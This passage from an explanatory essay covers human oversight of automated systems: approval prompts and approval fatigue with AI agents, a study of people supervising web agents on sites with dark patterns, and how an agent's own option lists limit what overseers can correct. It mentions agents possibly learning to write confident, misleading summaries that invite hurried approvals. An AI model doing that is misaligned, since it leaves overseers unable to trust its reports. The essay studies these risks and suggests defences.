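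She also depends on the car to detect when it needs help. The *TechDispatch* lists the belief that a system will do this among the common false assumptions about oversight, because a system may fail to detect that it can't handle a situation, or detect it and carry on. Uber's software detected something more than five seconds before the crash and used most of that time trying to classify it. If it had been set up to request help from a remote overseer only when it predicted a collision, the overseer would have had a second and a half to read and answer the request.

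### AI agents that ask for approval

An AI agent is software, usually built on a language model, that carries out a task in many steps, such as changing a program or ordering goods online. Agents often pause before a step and ask the user to approve it. The approval prompt offers one option, which the user can accept or refuse. Refusing is usually safer than it was for the drone's overseer, because an agent waiting for an answer is not normally at risk of a physical crash. Refusing can still cause problems if the agent stops after moving half of a company's files.

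The main problem is the number of approval prompts. At 30 seconds each, 200 prompts a day take an hour and 40 minutes to read. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes "approval fatigue", in which users stop paying close attention to what they approve, and argues that overseeing agents gradually erodes the skills and alertness that the work requires. Much of the paper's evidence comes from users' own accounts and from studies of other kinds of automation, so it is not yet clear how quickly this happens with agents.

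A high approval rate does not prove that users are fatigued, because the agent may be right most of the time. To check whether users are paying attention, Mitchell and colleagues suggest planting known errors among the requests. If a user catches only 5 of 20 planted errors, her approvals are not a reliable check, and her employer can give her a break or other work. But planting errors is also a form of workplace surveillance, and Mitchell and colleagues warn that an employer could use the results to judge her performance.

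Mitchell and colleagues also suggest that, before an important step, an agent could offer several alternatives instead of one recommendation to accept or reject. This might make users compare the options before they click. The paper does not test the idea, though, and a tired user may take the first of three options as readily as she would have clicked "approve".

An organisation can reduce prompts by deciding in advance what the agent may do without asking and what it may not do at all. Both kinds of setting remove choices from employees who cannot change them. An employee cannot approve a deletion, however sensible, if the agent may never delete customer records, and she cannot refuse an email if the agent may send emails without asking. These settings save her attention for decisions that need it, but they also move responsibility to whoever chose them. If the agent emails a customer's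 details to the wrong address without asking her, her employer can hardly blame her for not refusing.

### What people miss when they supervise an agent

Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, studied people who did tasks on websites themselves and people who supervised an agent doing them. The sites contained 16 kinds of "dark patterns", which are designs that manipulate users, for example with boxes ticked in advance or fees that appear late. The supervisors could take over at any time, and their screen showed the agent's plan in words beside its actions.

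Across the 16 designs, people avoided the manipulation on average 72% of the time when working alone and 85% when supervising. Supervisors did better on ten designs and worse on two, and everyone in both groups avoided the manipulation on the other four. The largest gain was for pre-ticked boxes, which people avoided 33% of the time alone and 80% as supervisors. Each percentage seems to be based on only about a dozen people, so the results for single designs are very uncertain.

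Part of the improvement arose because supervisors often ended the task when the agent did something unexpected, such as skipping the terms and conditions, and so avoided a trick they had not noticed. The study counts this as success, which is reasonable if the user mainly wants to avoid being cheated, but not if they need to complete the task, such as buying a train ticket. Supervisors were slightly less aware of the manipulation than people working alone (66% reported noticing none, compared with 59%).

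Tang and colleagues report, based mainly on what participants told them, that participants also felt less in control. Participants were happy to let the agent fill in forms or search through settings, but wanted to make decisions about money themselves. They were annoyed when it picked one of several reasonable products without asking. One participant said, "The AI agent clicked one for me; I did not even see other ones." Another accepted the bin bags the agent had chosen, then went back to the website, noticed that they might be too small and said she would not have bought them.

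People could still see the other products on the website and were free to intervene, but the agent's choice narrowed their attention much as a filter would have narrowed their options. The agents in the study used models from 2024 and 2025, and newer models may be harder to trick. But better agents would not necessarily lead people to look at the products those agents reject, and might give them less reason to.

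### When the overseen system writes the menu

One participant wanted the agent to present its top three choices and let her decide. That would probably have made her feel more in control, since even a small choice increased people's sense of autonomy in the drone experiment. But the agent would still have chosen the three options. If it had overlooked a delivery charge that the website showed only at the end, it could have offered her three products that seemed cheap only because their prices left out delivery.

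The driverless car at the roadworks has the same problem, and so does the one that overlooks a flooded road and then offers it as a route. An overseer is needed mainly when the system is wrong, and a list's average coverage can hide how poor it is in those cases. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent's first choice is right in 950 of 1,000 situations. In the other 50, its list of three options includes the right action 30 times. Its coverage is then 98%, but the overseer can correct at most 30 of its 50 errors.

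Suppose that a separate program draws up its own list with a coverage of 95%, and that its errors are independent of the agent's. Its list would include the right action in about 47 of the 50 difficult situations. But replacing the agent's list with this one would be a mistake, because the program would also leave out the right action in about 47 of the 950 situations that the agent had got right. If the overseer saw both lists, the right action would be missing in only two or three situations out of 1,000.

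A second program is therefore more useful here for adding options than for removing them. This gives the overseer a longer list, which is a drawback if she has only seven seconds to choose. The estimate is also optimistic, since two programs that use the same camera will share some of its errors. She could recover still more cases if she could enter an action that neither program had suggested, provided she can see the situation herself and not just the agent's description of it.

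The agent's description can mislead the overseer even when the right option is on the list. Companies often train AI systems on people's reactions to them, and Mitchell and colleagues warn that hurried approvals could then teach an agent to write confident summaries that are easy to skim. Such summaries would invite more hurried approvals. To guard against this, a company could check some summaries against the record of what the agent did and exclude unverified approvals from the training data.

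Tang and colleagues propose that agents should show which parts of a page they inspected and which options they considered before asking for confirmation. A user who sees that the agent never opened the page with the delivery charges can then check that page. An investigator could later use the same record to tell whether the overseer rejected a better option or was never shown it.
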